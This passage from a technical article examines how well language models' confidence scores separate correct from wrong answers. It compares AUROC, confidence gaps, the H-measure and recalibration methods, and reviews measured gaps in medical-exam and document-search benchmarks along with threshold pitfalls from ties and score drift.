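Recalibrating scores before comparing gaps, as the previous section recommended, does not help here. Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, replaces each score with the observed share of correct answers, but never lets the new values fall as the original scores rise. It therefore has to merge System B's answers at 0.99 and 0.95 into one group with a confidence of 900/910, or 0.989. In System A, it merges the answers at 0.80 and 0.60 into a group at 90/190, or 0.47. The gaps become 0.47 for System A and 0.89 for System B, and the ten errors in System B still have a confidence of 0.989. System B's wider gap is a fair summary of all the answers, since System B does separate most of its errors better, but it gives very little information about the top of the scale.

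In other cases, the gap differs clearly between two models with almost the same AUROC. Wu and Lee (2014), in *Alternative Performance Measures for Prediction Models*, simulated a model of disease risk and added one of two markers to it. One marker was equally informative for everyone. The other was most informative for people whose predicted risk was close to the average, and it moved many of them to a clearly high or low risk. AUROC rose from 0.822 to 0.841 with one marker and to 0.844 with the other, while the scaled Brier score rose by 0.038 and 0.057, respectively. Wu and Lee prove that, for their models, the change in this score equals the change in the gap.

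Neither measure reflects how much harm each error does. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves a related result for the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which averages the error rate among accepted answers over all coverage levels. If two wrong answers swap places in the ranking, AURC stays the same, even if one does far more harm. The same argument applies to AUROC. In the message-sorting example, a mistaken $1,000 refund could have the highest confidence and a useless tracking link the lowest, or the reverse, and neither measure would change. *UtilityBench* proposes weighting each error by its harm as well as its rank.

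### Higher AUROC, more missed patients

In a study of chest X-rays, AUROC and the share of sick patients detected moved in opposite directions. *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (Shu, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on a set of 42,918 images for four conditions: an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), fluid in the lungs (edema), a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion).

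They rotated each image by 15 and 30 degrees in both directions and measured how much an image model's internal representation of it changed. They then sorted the images into four groups of roughly equal size, from the most stable (G1) to the least stable (G4), using cut-offs from separate validation images. This step needs no diagnosis, so a hospital could do it for new patients.

With a threshold of 0.5, recall, the share of patients with the condition whom the model detects, was 0.25 to 0.30 lower in G4 than in the more stable groups. Yet AUROC was higher. For cardiomegaly it changed as follows:

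| Model | AUROC in G1 | AUROC in G4 |
|---|---|---|
| CXR-MAE | 0.680 | 0.813 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.735 | 0.851 |
| ResNet50 | 0.650 | 0.797 |

Here, AUROC compares the predicted probability of disease between patients with and without the condition, rather than confidence between correct and wrong answers, but it is calculated the same way and can hide errors in the same way. Suppose a model gave every sick patient a probability of 0.45 and every healthy patient 0.10. AUROC would be 1, but a threshold of 0.5 would miss every sick patient. Shu and colleagues likewise explain their result by saying that AUROC measures ranking, not calibration or absolute sensitivity.

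Their confidence figures fit this explanation. They define confidence as the probability of whichever diagnosis the model considers more likely. From G1 to G4, mean confidence for healthy patients rose by 0.10 to 0.16, depending on the model and condition. For sick patients it changed by about 0.05 or less. The models detected far fewer of the sick patients in G4 but were about as confident on them as in G1. The study does not report mean confidence for missed patients alone, so the number of high-confidence errors is unclear.

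It is also unclear how much of the drop in recall comes from the unstable images themselves. Patients in G4 were on average 11 years younger than those in G1, and the conditions may look different in younger patients. Shu and colleagues resampled the other groups to have the same share of sick patients as G4, and the difference in recall remained. This is weak evidence that instability is the cause, because recall is computed from sick patients only, so randomly changing their share leaves it the same on average. Whatever the cause, a hospital that checked only AUROC would have concluded that the models worked best on G4, where they missed sick patients most often.

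### Does AUROC use the same yardstick for every system?

Hand has a more fundamental objection, which applies even when the curves do not cross. In terms of accepting answers, it starts from two kinds of mistake: accepting a wrong answer and escalating a correct one. Let c be the cost of a false acceptance and 1 − c the cost of a needless escalation, so that c = 0.9 means a false acceptance is nine times as bad. The loss at a threshold is

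loss = c × (share of answers that are wrong and accepted) + (1 − c) × (share of answers that are correct and escalated)

For any given c, some threshold makes this loss as small as possible. If we do not know c, we can say how likely each value is and average the smallest losses. Hand shows that AUROC amounts to such an average. If the best thresholds follow the distribution of the system's own scores, then

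average smallest loss = 2p(1 − p)(1 − AUROC)

where p is the accuracy. The trouble is that each system has different scores, and each has its own relation between c and the best threshold. AUROC therefore assumes one set of likely costs for one system and another set for the next. But how bad it is to send a customer the wrong answer depends on the business and not on which model produced it. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, and then deciding who is taller by comparing the numbers.

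In System A, the only difficult choice is whether to accept the 190 answers at 0.80 and 0.60, which include 100 errors. Accepting them is worthwhile only if a false acceptance is less than 0.9 times as bad as a needless escalation. In System B, the difficult choice is whether to accept the 910 answers at 0.99 and 0.95, which include ten errors. Accepting them is worthwhile unless a false acceptance is more than 90 times as bad as a needless escalation. Hand's method first draws straight lines across the dents in each curve, which raises both AUROCs to 0.95. It then puts all the weight that matters on these two ratios, so the equal AUROCs describe System A's loss at a ratio of 0.9 and System B's loss at a ratio of 90.

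Hand proposes the H measure, which uses the same distribution of costs for every classifier. It is 0 for a useless classifier and 1 for a perfect one. On a small set of bank customers, one model predicted good and bad outcomes from personal details such as age and number of children, and another from mortgage and loan payments. The second had the higher AUROC (0.591 versus 0.567) but the lower H measure (0.035 versus 0.038). The two measures can therefore rank models differently, though both models were close to useless and the difference in H was tiny.

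The H-measure still depends on a chosen distribution of costs. Hand's 2009 default was symmetric, with equal costs the most likely. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, recommend a version that treats errors on the rarer class as more serious. For a model that gets one answer in ten wrong, this version gives the most weight to the case where accepting a wrong answer is nine times as serious as escalating a correct one. They also accept AUROC as a measure of how separate two groups are, but object to using it to compare how well classifiers make decisions.

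### The reply to Hand

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the problem comes from Hand's assumption that users always choose the best threshold. Many users don't know how to find it, and the best threshold on test data may not be the best one later. They suggest a different interpretation. Pick one of the answers at random, use its score as the threshold, and treat all values of c as equally likely, whatever the threshold. The expected loss, on a scale where it equals the share of answers handled wrongly, is then

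expected loss = 2p(1 − p)(1 − AUROC) + [p² + (1 − p)²] / 2

The assumed costs no longer depend on the system, so AUROC is coherent in this sense.

But few companies would choose a threshold this way. For Systems A and B, the formula gives about 0.43, of which only 0.018 comes from imperfect ranking. The other 0.41 comes from setting the threshold at random, and a system with a perfect ranking would have it too.

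Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...*, make a similar point. They agree that AUROC is coherent when used this way but consider it inappropriate, because it treats accepting almost nothing and accepting almost everything as equally likely. They see a better case for rank-based thresholds in screening, where staff can check only a fixed share of cases. For example, a company that can review 20% of its messages would escalate the 20% with the lowest confidence, whatever their scores. But if the company knows that share in advance, it can count the errors at that coverage directly instead of averaging over all coverages.

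Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, turn this disagreement into a general rule: the right measure depends on how people will set the threshold. They also object to a common reading of Hand's work, that AUROC is fundamentally flawed for every purpose. Assuming that all values of c are equally likely, they derive these matches:

| Threshold | Matching measure |
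|---|---|
| A fixed number, such as 0.9 | Share of answers handled wrongly at that threshold |
| A random number from 0 to 1 | Mean absolute error, which is (1 − gap) / 2 if correct and wrong answers have equal weight |
| The value of c itself | Brier score |
| Whatever number escalates a share c of the answers | AUROC |

The confidence gap thus corresponds to drawing a threshold at random from the whole scale. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe this as arguably unrealistic and mainly useful as a worst case. It also explains why System B's gap is wider, because a random threshold is more likely to fall between 0.60 and 0.95 than between 0.80 and 0.95.

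They also give an example in which the choice of measure reverses the ranking of two models. A naive Bayes model had an AUROC of 0.791, and a decision tree had 0.671. If users adjusted the share of cases assigned to each class according to the costs, naive Bayes had the lower expected loss, 0.188 versus 0.248. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, its expected loss was higher, 0.510 versus 0.375.

Software that accepts every answer with a confidence of 0.9 or above uses a fixed threshold, which neither AUROC nor the gap takes into account. A better measure for this software is the number of answers it handles wrongly. That number is 90 for System A, all correct answers that employees review needlessly, and 10 for System B, all wrong answers that reach customers. This count makes System B look nine times better, which is reasonable only if a wrong answer to a customer does no more harm than an unnecessary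 review.

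## How large is the gap in current language models?

Measured gaps in language models range from slightly below zero to about 0.22, and most are under 0.06. Researchers usually ask models to state their confidence as a percentage, so their tables show a gap of 0.06 as 6 points.

### Medical examinations

In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 multiple-choice questions, consisting of 655 from medical licensing examinations and two GPT-4 rewordings of each. The models had to divide 100% among the four options. Average confidence across all 12 models was 76.1% on correct answers and 74.4% on wrong ones. The gap was 3.1 points for the six most accurate models and 0.1 for the other six. Four models were more confident on average when they were wrong.

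GPT-4o had one of the widest gaps, 5.4 points (mean confidence was 64.4 for correct answers and 59.0 for wrong ones). With about 1,450 correct and 515 wrong answers, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even though each question appears three times. But confidence had a standard deviation of 14 to 16 points within each group, so the gap is only 0.34 standard deviations. If the scores in each group were normally distributed, the AUROC would be about 0.60.

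All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six mostly newer models on 2,000 medical questions each, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100 in response to a second prompt. GPT-5 answered 91.1% of the questions correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.063, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 88.6% correctly, with an ECE of 0.060. GPT-4o had the worst ECE of the six, 0.127.

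Boie and colleagues plot confidence by correctness in a supplementary figure, but their article gives no numerical gap or AUROC. ECE can't replace either measure because it measures calibration rather than discrimination, and it doesn't count high-confidence errors. A model that always reports 90% confidence and is always right has an ECE of 0.10, which contradicts Boie and colleagues' statement that an ECE of 0.10 translates into at least one "confidently wrong" recommendation in ten decisions.

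Xu, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the Large Language Models*, tested four systems in March 2025 on 237 questions from China's nurse licensing examination. The systems rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10, and ratings of 8 or more counted as high. They gave high ratings to between 88% and 94% of their wrong answers and between 97% and nearly 100% of their correct ones. GPT-4o gave high ratings to 67 of its 71 wrong answers and 165 of its 166 correct ones. Accepting only its high-confidence answers would have lowered the error rate from 30.0% to 28.9%.

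Xu and colleagues single out DeepSeek V3, the only system for which the share of high-confidence answers did not differ significantly between correct and wrong answers (98.5% versus 94.3%, p = 0.16). They suggest that its training on Chinese medical text may have reduced misjudgments of confidence. The result hardly supports this, because the lack of a clear difference is either a weakness in the confidence score or a sign that 35 wrong answers are too few to detect a difference.

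### Agents that search for evidence

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six models as agents that search files with software tools. In the September 2026 audit, the models answered 41 questions about a synthetic collection of financial and insurance documents. They answered each question three times and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The folder held only the documents needed for the answer in the "clean" condition and the whole collection in the "buried" condition.

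In the buried condition, 167 wrong answers came with a numerical confidence. The confidence was 80 or more for 120 of them (72%) and below 50 for only 15.

Sánchez also reports the number of answers, accuracy and mean confidence in each of four confidence bands. We can roughly estimate the gap from these figures if we assume that correct and wrong answers in the same band have the same mean confidence. The table compares the estimates for the buried condition with the gaps that Omar and colleagues measured.

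| Task | Model | Mean on correct answers | Mean on wrong answers | Gap in points | Estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical questions | Llama-3-70B | 59.5 | 53.6 | 5.9 | 0.57 |
| | GPT-4o | 64.4 | 59.0 | 5.4 | 0.60 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.5 | 67.4 | 3.2 | 0.58 |
| | Mixtral-8×7B | 85.5 | 83.0 | 2.5 | 0.55 |
| | Qwen2-72B | 58.6 | 56.5 | 2.1 | 0.53 |
| | Gemini | 87.2 | 85.6 | 1.6 | 0.53 |
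| | Claude 3 Opus | 68.9 | 67.3 | 1.6 | 0.53 |
| | GPT-4 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 1.2 | 0.51 |
| | Llama OpenBio | 77.7 | 78.1 | −0.4 | 0.50 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 79.7 | 80.3 | −0.6 | 0.49 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 81.6 | 82.9 | −1.2 | 0.49 |
| | Qwen2-7B | 74.5 | 76.4 | −1.9 | 0.47 |
| Buried documents | Qwen3.8-Max | about 91 | about 69 | about 22 | 0.85 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 99 | about 80 | about 18 | 0.66 |
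| | Claude Fable 5 | about 90 | about 79 | about 11 | 0.70 |
| | GLM-5.3 | about 91 | about 80 | about 10 | 0.76 |
| | Muse Spark 1.2 | about 96 | about 90 | about 6 | 0.60 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 98 | about 96 | about 3 | 0.57 |

Neither study reports AUROC. The clinical AUROC estimates assume normally distributed scores, and the agent estimates treat answers within the same band as tied. Gaps are calculated from unrounded means.

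Gemini 3.1 Pro has a wider gap than GLM-5.3 but a lower AUROC, and its gap is wider for the same reason that System B's was wider than System A's. Nine of Gemini's 31 wrong answers had a confidence below 80, including six that averaged only 23, and these nine lower the mean confidence of its wrong answers. Another 21 had a confidence of 90 or more, compared with only seven of GLM-5.3's 23 wrong answers.

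The gap also depends heavily on the task. In the clean condition, all 122 of Gemini's answers had a confidence of at least 90, with a mean of 99.9. Since 18 of them were wrong, the gap was at most about 1 point, compared with about 18 points when the documents were buried. Claude Fable 5's estimated gap was about 4 points in the clean condition and 11 in the buried one. One possible explanation is that a model has an obvious reason to lower its confidence when its search finds nothing, but not when it misreads the right document.

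The order of the six models is uncertain because each gave only 23 to 32 wrong answers, many of them repeated attempts at the same question. Sánchez declines to rank the models even by accuracy.

### Correct answers marked wrong

The grading in this audit was also unreliable. The program marked an answer correct if it contained the expected text or number, so it rejected correct answers that had a date in another format or "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". A matcher that allowed such variants changed 46 answers from wrong to right across both conditions. For one question, the grading required a detail that the question didn't ask for. Twelve of the 36 answers to it passed, all from three models that included the detail anyway.

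When Sánchez rescored the answers with an automated judge, the share of wrong answers that had a confidence of 80 or more fell from 72% to about 50%. This implies that roughly 70 of the 120 high-confidence errors were no longer counted as errors. The new scores are provisional, and a human check of 34 answers that the judge had upgraded found four that should not have been. Still, many of the apparent high-confidence errors were probably correct.

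Grading mistakes of this kind make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a share f of the answers labelled wrong are actually correct, and their mean confidence is the same as that of other correct answers. Then

measured gap = (1 − f) × true gap

Grading errors shrink the measured gap more as models improve. Suppose the grader rejects 2% of correct answers, and a model answers 1,000 questions with a true gap of 20 points. If the model gets 600 right, the grader marks 12 of them wrong, along with the 400 actual errors, and the measured gap is 19.4 points. If it gets 950 right, the grader marks 19 of them wrong, along with only 50 actual errors, and the measured gap falls to 14.5 points.

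*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested models from two families on the same 100 trivia questions. After correction for errors in the benchmark's answer key, stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, while agreement with three further samples reached only 0.765 and 0.790. The results for stated confidence are very good, but the models made only nine and eight errors. With nine errors, moving one from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would lower AUROC by 0.11.

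### Stated confidence and token probabilities

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec et al., 2025) compared two confidence scores for the same answers. Nine models answered 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination. One score was the confidence each model stated, from 0 to 100, and the other was the token probability of the letter it chose. AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence and from 0.70 to 0.87 for token probability, and it was higher for token probability in every model.

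Bentegeac and colleagues measured GPT-4's confidence in two ways, by stated confidence and by token probability, and for each chose the threshold that best separated correct answers from wrong ones. Both thresholds accepted about 70% of the correct answers, but the stated-confidence threshold also accepted 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 17% for the token-probability threshold.

These models are old, and the study left out Claude and Gemini because their interfaces did not return token probabilities. But the pattern also appears in some newer open models. Kumaran (2026) tested Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 on two sets of multiple-choice questions in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. AUROC was 0.51 to 0.68 for the models' stated numerical confidence and 0.62 to 0.80 for recalibrated token probability.

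The language of the questions matters too. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares stated confidence with token probability for seven models on a multiple-choice test in English and in African languages. The two scores had about the same ECE in English, but in the African languages ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. Stated confidence ranked answers less well than token probability in both English and the African languages.

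### How the measurement changes the result

Token probability also has a weakness, because it depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets. They kept the answers, stated confidence and correctness labels fixed, and changed only the prompt that preceded each answer when they measured its token probabilities.

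Token probability had a mean AUROC of 0.568 when computed after a bare question, well below the 0.702 of stated confidence. When computed in the prompt that had originally produced the answers, its AUROC was 0.757. This switched which of the two scores was better in eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set, counting only cases that the confidence intervals support. The mean token score for the same answers also rose from 0.149 to 0.732.

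This doesn't undermine the medical comparison, because Bentegeac and colleagues read the probabilities while the model was answering. Their questions were also multiple-choice, and for that format Kim and Kang found a much smaller effect (0.043 in AUROC on average) that never changed which score was better. For free-text answers, though, a comparison is hard to interpret without the full prompt.

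Stated confidence also changed by 4 to 8 points on average when Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers again in equivalent wording. With a threshold of 80, these changes reversed 4% to 9% of the decisions to accept or escalate.

Kim and Kang also asked the models to rate answers that the researchers supplied. Correct answers scored only 5.6 points higher on average than plausible wrong answers to the same question. The correct answer scored lower in 22% of the pairs and the same in 46%. Comparing answers to the same question is a stricter test than measuring the usual gap, which compares answers to different questions. The usual gap can be wide because a model is less confident on hard questions, where it makes more mistakes. Little of the gap remains when the question is held fixed, which removes this effect.

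### Why wrong answers get high scores

Narrow gaps arise partly because models use few confidence values, most of them high. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions from three benchmarks, and GPT-5.2 gave 95 on 42.1%. Each of the six models studied used only 15 to 28 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a small on-device language model, found that the model's confidence was near 100% almost regardless of its accuracy.

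Confidence scores can bunch together without ruining the ranking. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) studied nine models on three benchmarks and found that a single stated confidence score ranked cases surprisingly well, although it left only a few usable thresholds. Bunching doesn't explain why so many wrong answers end up in the highest-confidence group.

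The size of the gap may depend partly on the kind of mistake. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measures the confidence that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 report before and after working on a question. Hallucinated answers had the highest confidence of any error type, 0.837 before and 0.758 after, and reasoning errors had the lowest. A test of obscure facts could therefore produce a narrower gap than a test of logic, even for the same model.

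Kumaran proposes that stated confidence reflects a model's readiness to stand by its answer more than the chance that the answer is correct. In the experiment, a model answered a question and rated its confidence. In a separate step, which the first prompts did not mention, it saw its answer again and chose between giving it to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness. The median difference in AUROC was 0.20, compared with only 0.02 for token probability. Four reasoning models, including Kimi K2 Think and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, showed the same pattern for stated confidence.

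Kumaran tested a simpler explanation for this pattern. If a model withholds every answer below a certain confidence, its confidence will be a very good predictor of whether it withholds an answer, even if that confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model withheld an answer, but it predicted correctness barely better than chance. In Gemma 4, shifting the model's internal state in a direction linked to stated confidence also changed how often it withheld answers.

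Noise that affects both the rating and the later choice might still explain some of this. Either way, a company that filters answers by confidence has much the same problem, because a large part of the variation in stated confidence has little to do with whether the answer is right.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the high numbers inside two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. They took wrong answers that the model had rated highly, replaced each with the correct answer and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. In some cases this sharply reduced the model's preference for high numbers over low ones, and the researchers used those cases to trace the internal components that produced it. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the preference.

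Changing the activity of ten components also improved calibration on a set of factual questions. ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.018 for Llama. This is good evidence that the components raise stated confidence, but not that the intervention widened the gap, since lowering every score to the model's overall accuracy would also reduce ECE. For Llama, the intervention with the lowest ECE had a Brier score of 0.161, while a weaker one with an ECE of 0.063 had a better Brier score of 0.146. The stronger intervention probably removed some information about which answers were correct. Both models date from 2024 and are very small, so the same circuits may not exist in current frontier models.

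Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, is another likely cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after tuning. Tuning made the models more accurate but raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of their token probabilities by an average of 13 percentage points. Using the chat format added almost 3 more points.

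Each tuned model then gave its confidence in the same answers twice, once with the answer shown as its own reply and once with it shown as part of the user's message. Stated percentages were 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own, though the difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B. Adding the same number of points to every answer would leave the gap unchanged, but it would put more wrong answers above a fixed threshold. Presenting the answer as the user's is a simple way to reduce this problem.

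### Models from the second half of 2026

There is less evidence on the newest models. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, from October 2026, reports a correlation of 0.119 between confidence and correctness for 324 answers from Claude Fable 5. The standard deviation of confidence was 7.0 points. The gap equals the correlation times this standard deviation, divided by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. For any accuracy between 10% and 90%, the gap is between 1.7 and 2.8 points, far less than the 11 points estimated for the same model on buried documents. However, judging a writer's age from a short text is a very different task, and the model may have had little evidence to use.

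In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Sol and five models they call "decision models", including GPT-6 Luna, to check 9,852 items for five kinds of hallucination. The two GPT-6 models were more overconfident than the other four models. The decision models' confidence separated correct verdicts from wrong ones only moderately.

Not every new model is overconfident. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al. (2026) asked models to name the author of an anonymous text and state their confidence. When Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, gave a confidence of 25% or more, it named the right person 87% of the time. A threshold of 0.25 therefore keeps the error rate among accepted answers at 13%, so a threshold of 0.9 would make little sense for this model on this task. In the nursing examination, by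 contrast, 29% of the answers that GPT-4o gave with a confidence of 8 or more out of 10 were wrong.

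## Does a small gap make a threshold harder to choose?

Not by itself, because rescaling can widen a gap without giving a company any better thresholds to choose from. The ten answers used in earlier sections have a gap of 0.04. Replacing each score x with 5(x − 0.8) widens it to 0.20:

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.82 | 0.04 |
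| Rescaled scores | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.75, 0.50, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.20 |

AUROC is still 0.71, and each old threshold has an equivalent on the new scale. For example, a threshold of 0.90 becomes 0.50 and accepts the same six correct answers and two wrong ones. A company would have a problem only if it kept the threshold at 0.90, which accepts a single answer on the new scale.

A score can rank answers very well and still misclassify many of them if the threshold is wrong. In *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026), Jev scored each candidate answer on a list as true or false. On arithmetic questions, correct candidates nearly always scored higher than wrong ones (AUROC 0.985). But wrong candidates often scored above 0.5, and Jev judged every candidate correctly on only 88 of 200 lists. Because the ranking was so good, a higher threshold would probably prevent many of these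 errors.

### What recalibration can improve

Recalibration also rescales the scores, so it has similar limits. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare the accuracy of the accepted answers with the best accuracy possible at the same coverage. If a is the model's overall accuracy and c is the coverage, a perfect ranking gives

best accuracy = 1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a

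In the ten-answer example, a threshold of 0.90 accepts eight answers, six of them correct, so their accuracy is 75%. A perfect ranking would put all seven correct answers among the eight accepted, for an accuracy of 87.5%. Rabanser and Papernot call this 12.5-percentage-point difference the selective classification gap. It is different from the confidence gap. The rescaling above makes the confidence gap five times as wide but leaves the selective classification gap at 12.5 points.

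This shortfall comes partly from questions with no clear answer or a model that is too weak, and partly from ranking wrong answers above correct ones. Recalibrating the scores with a curve that always rises, as in Platt scaling, can make a threshold easier to choose. But it keeps the ranking, so the system accepts the same answers as before at any given coverage.

Temperature scaling, the most common recalibration method for neural networks, can slightly change the order of answers by confidence if there are more than two options. At a temperature of 2, it takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.71, 0.145 and 0.145 to the three options of one question, and 0.70, 0.30 and 0 to those of another. The top probabilities become 0.53 and 0.60, so the second question's answer now ranks above the first's.

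The effect is usually small. Rabanser and Papernot tested three image classifiers on photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling made the classifiers much better calibrated but left the selective classification gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained copies of a network reduced the gap the most, because averaging can change how the answers are ranked. Their main experiments do not cover language models, but the argument about rising curves is mathematical and applies to any confidence score.

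Recalibration can leave a company with fewer thresholds to choose from. Histogram binning gives all the scores in a range the same new value, so no threshold can separate them. Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for selective prediction. They treat isotonic regression as harmless, but it can merge scores too, as it did with System B's answers at 0.99 and 0.95.

### When the scores drift

A narrow gap matters if all the scores shift by a fixed amount. Suppose two models' confidence scores follow normal distributions, one narrow and one wide, and each model's threshold is the mean confidence of its correct answers. Then every score rises by 0.01.

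| | Narrow scores | Wide scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence on correct answers (the threshold) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Mean confidence on wrong answers | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation in each group | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Wrong answers accepted before the rise | 16% | 16% |
| Wrong answers accepted after the rise | 31% | 18% |
| Correct answers accepted before the rise | 50% | 50% |
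| Correct answers accepted after the rise | 69% | 54% |

The same rise of 0.01 is half a standard deviation for the narrow scores but a tenth for the wide ones. If both models are right 90% of the time, the number of wrong answers that reach customers rises from 16 to 31 per 1,000 with the narrow scores, and from 16 to 18 with the wide ones. With the narrow scores, the error rate among accepted answers rises only from 3.4% to 4.7%, because the system also accepts more correct answers, so this rate understates the increase in wrong answers.

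A fall of 0.01 would cause the opposite problem. The model with narrow scores would then accept only 31% of its correct answers, and employees would have to review the rest.

Stretching the narrow scores after the shift doesn't help, because the effect of the shift depends on its size relative to the spread of the scores. Multiplying the scores by five would widen the gap from 0.02 to 0.10, but it would also increase the shift from 0.01 to 0.05, which is still half a standard deviation.

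Commercial models' scores do vary by this much. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *XDecideBench*, sent the same request twelve times to Microsoft-Decision-1, a decision model like Jev, and the probability of one option varied by up to 0.03. They also sent eight fixed requests at the start and end of their test runs, and the probabilities differed by up to 0.032. However, the model's overall results barely changed when they repeated thousands of requests, so most of the variation was probably random rather than a shift in all the scores together.

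Moving the threshold cannot correct for random variation that changes the order of the narrow scores. If we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every score, AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.69 for the narrow scores and stays at 0.76 for the wide ones.

A company can detect a common shift without any labelled answers by watching coverage. In the example with 90% accuracy, coverage rises from 47% to 65% for the narrow scores. Resetting the threshold to accept 47% of the answers again would cancel the shift exactly. This only works if the questions stay about equally hard. When Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on corrupted images and on tissue scans from a different hospital, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell further below the best possible at the same coverage.

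### When many answers have the same score

Scores that bunch together often tie as well. In this invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers but uses only three confidence values, and its gap is about 0.05:

| Confidence | Answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 600 | 18 |
| 0.95 | 350 | 42 |
| 0.80 | 50 | 20 |

A threshold of 1.00 accepts 600 answers, and 3.0% of them are wrong. A threshold of 0.95 accepts 950 answers, and 6.3% are wrong. No threshold gives a result between these two, so a company that allows at most 5% errors has to use 1.00, which gives 60% coverage. It could also accept a random 171 of the 350 tied answers, which would raise coverage to 77% with an expected error rate of 5%. But customers whose messages got the same score would then be treated differently at random.

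Sun and colleagues counted the different thresholds available in practice with stated confidence. Across 25 combinations of model and benchmark, the median was six and the range was one to 13. GPT-5-nano gave the same confidence every time. In the median case, 58% of the answers shared a single confidence value, so moving the threshold past that value would change coverage by 58 percentage points.

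When Sun and colleagues asked for more digits, with confidence given to three decimals, the ranking got worse in all six combinations they tested. For GPT-4o-mini on biomedical questions, the area under the precision–recall curve, another measure of ranking, fell from 0.936 to 0.580, below the 0.62 or so, or more, expected from random scores on these benchmarks.

Collecting more information about each case did produce finer scores. Sun and colleagues asked the model ten yes-or-no questions about each case and combined the answers with a logistic regression fitted to labelled examples. The median number of thresholds rose from six to 228, and the largest group of tied answers shrank from 58% to 3%. But this method takes ten calls to the model instead of one, and it improved the ranking in only four of the 25 combinations. It often made the ranking worse for strong models, so a company with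 a strong model might do better with six thresholds than with 228.

Ties can also lower AUROC, since each tied pair counts as only one half. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) uses a confidence scale with four levels. Among the models that passed its screen, those that kept a larger share of their answers tended to have a lower AUROC (a correlation of −0.80). The study attributes this to the coarse scale, which leaves little variation when a model keeps nearly all its answers.

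Rounding creates ties between different scores. Jev and GPT-6 Luna return probabilities with two decimals. If we round the scores in the drift example this way, 20% of the correct answers land on exactly 0.90 for the narrow scores, compared with 4% on exactly 0.70 for the wide scores. With the narrow scores, moving the threshold by 0.01 can therefore change the share of accepted correct answers by 20 percentage points.

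Two decimals are usually enough when scores are more widely spread. When Šuppa and Kopčan rounded probabilities to two decimals before fitting their thresholds, the error rate among accepted answers changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

### When the threshold comes from another model

Copying a threshold from another model, or using 0.90 because it sounds safe, is especially risky when scores fall in a narrow range. Suppose confidence scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.95 for correct answers and 0.93 for wrong ones, and a standard deviation of 0.02 for each group. A threshold of 0.90 accepts 99% of the correct answers and 93% of the wrong ones. If another model has the same gap and spread but its scores are 0.10 lower, the same threshold accepts less than 1% of its correct answers.

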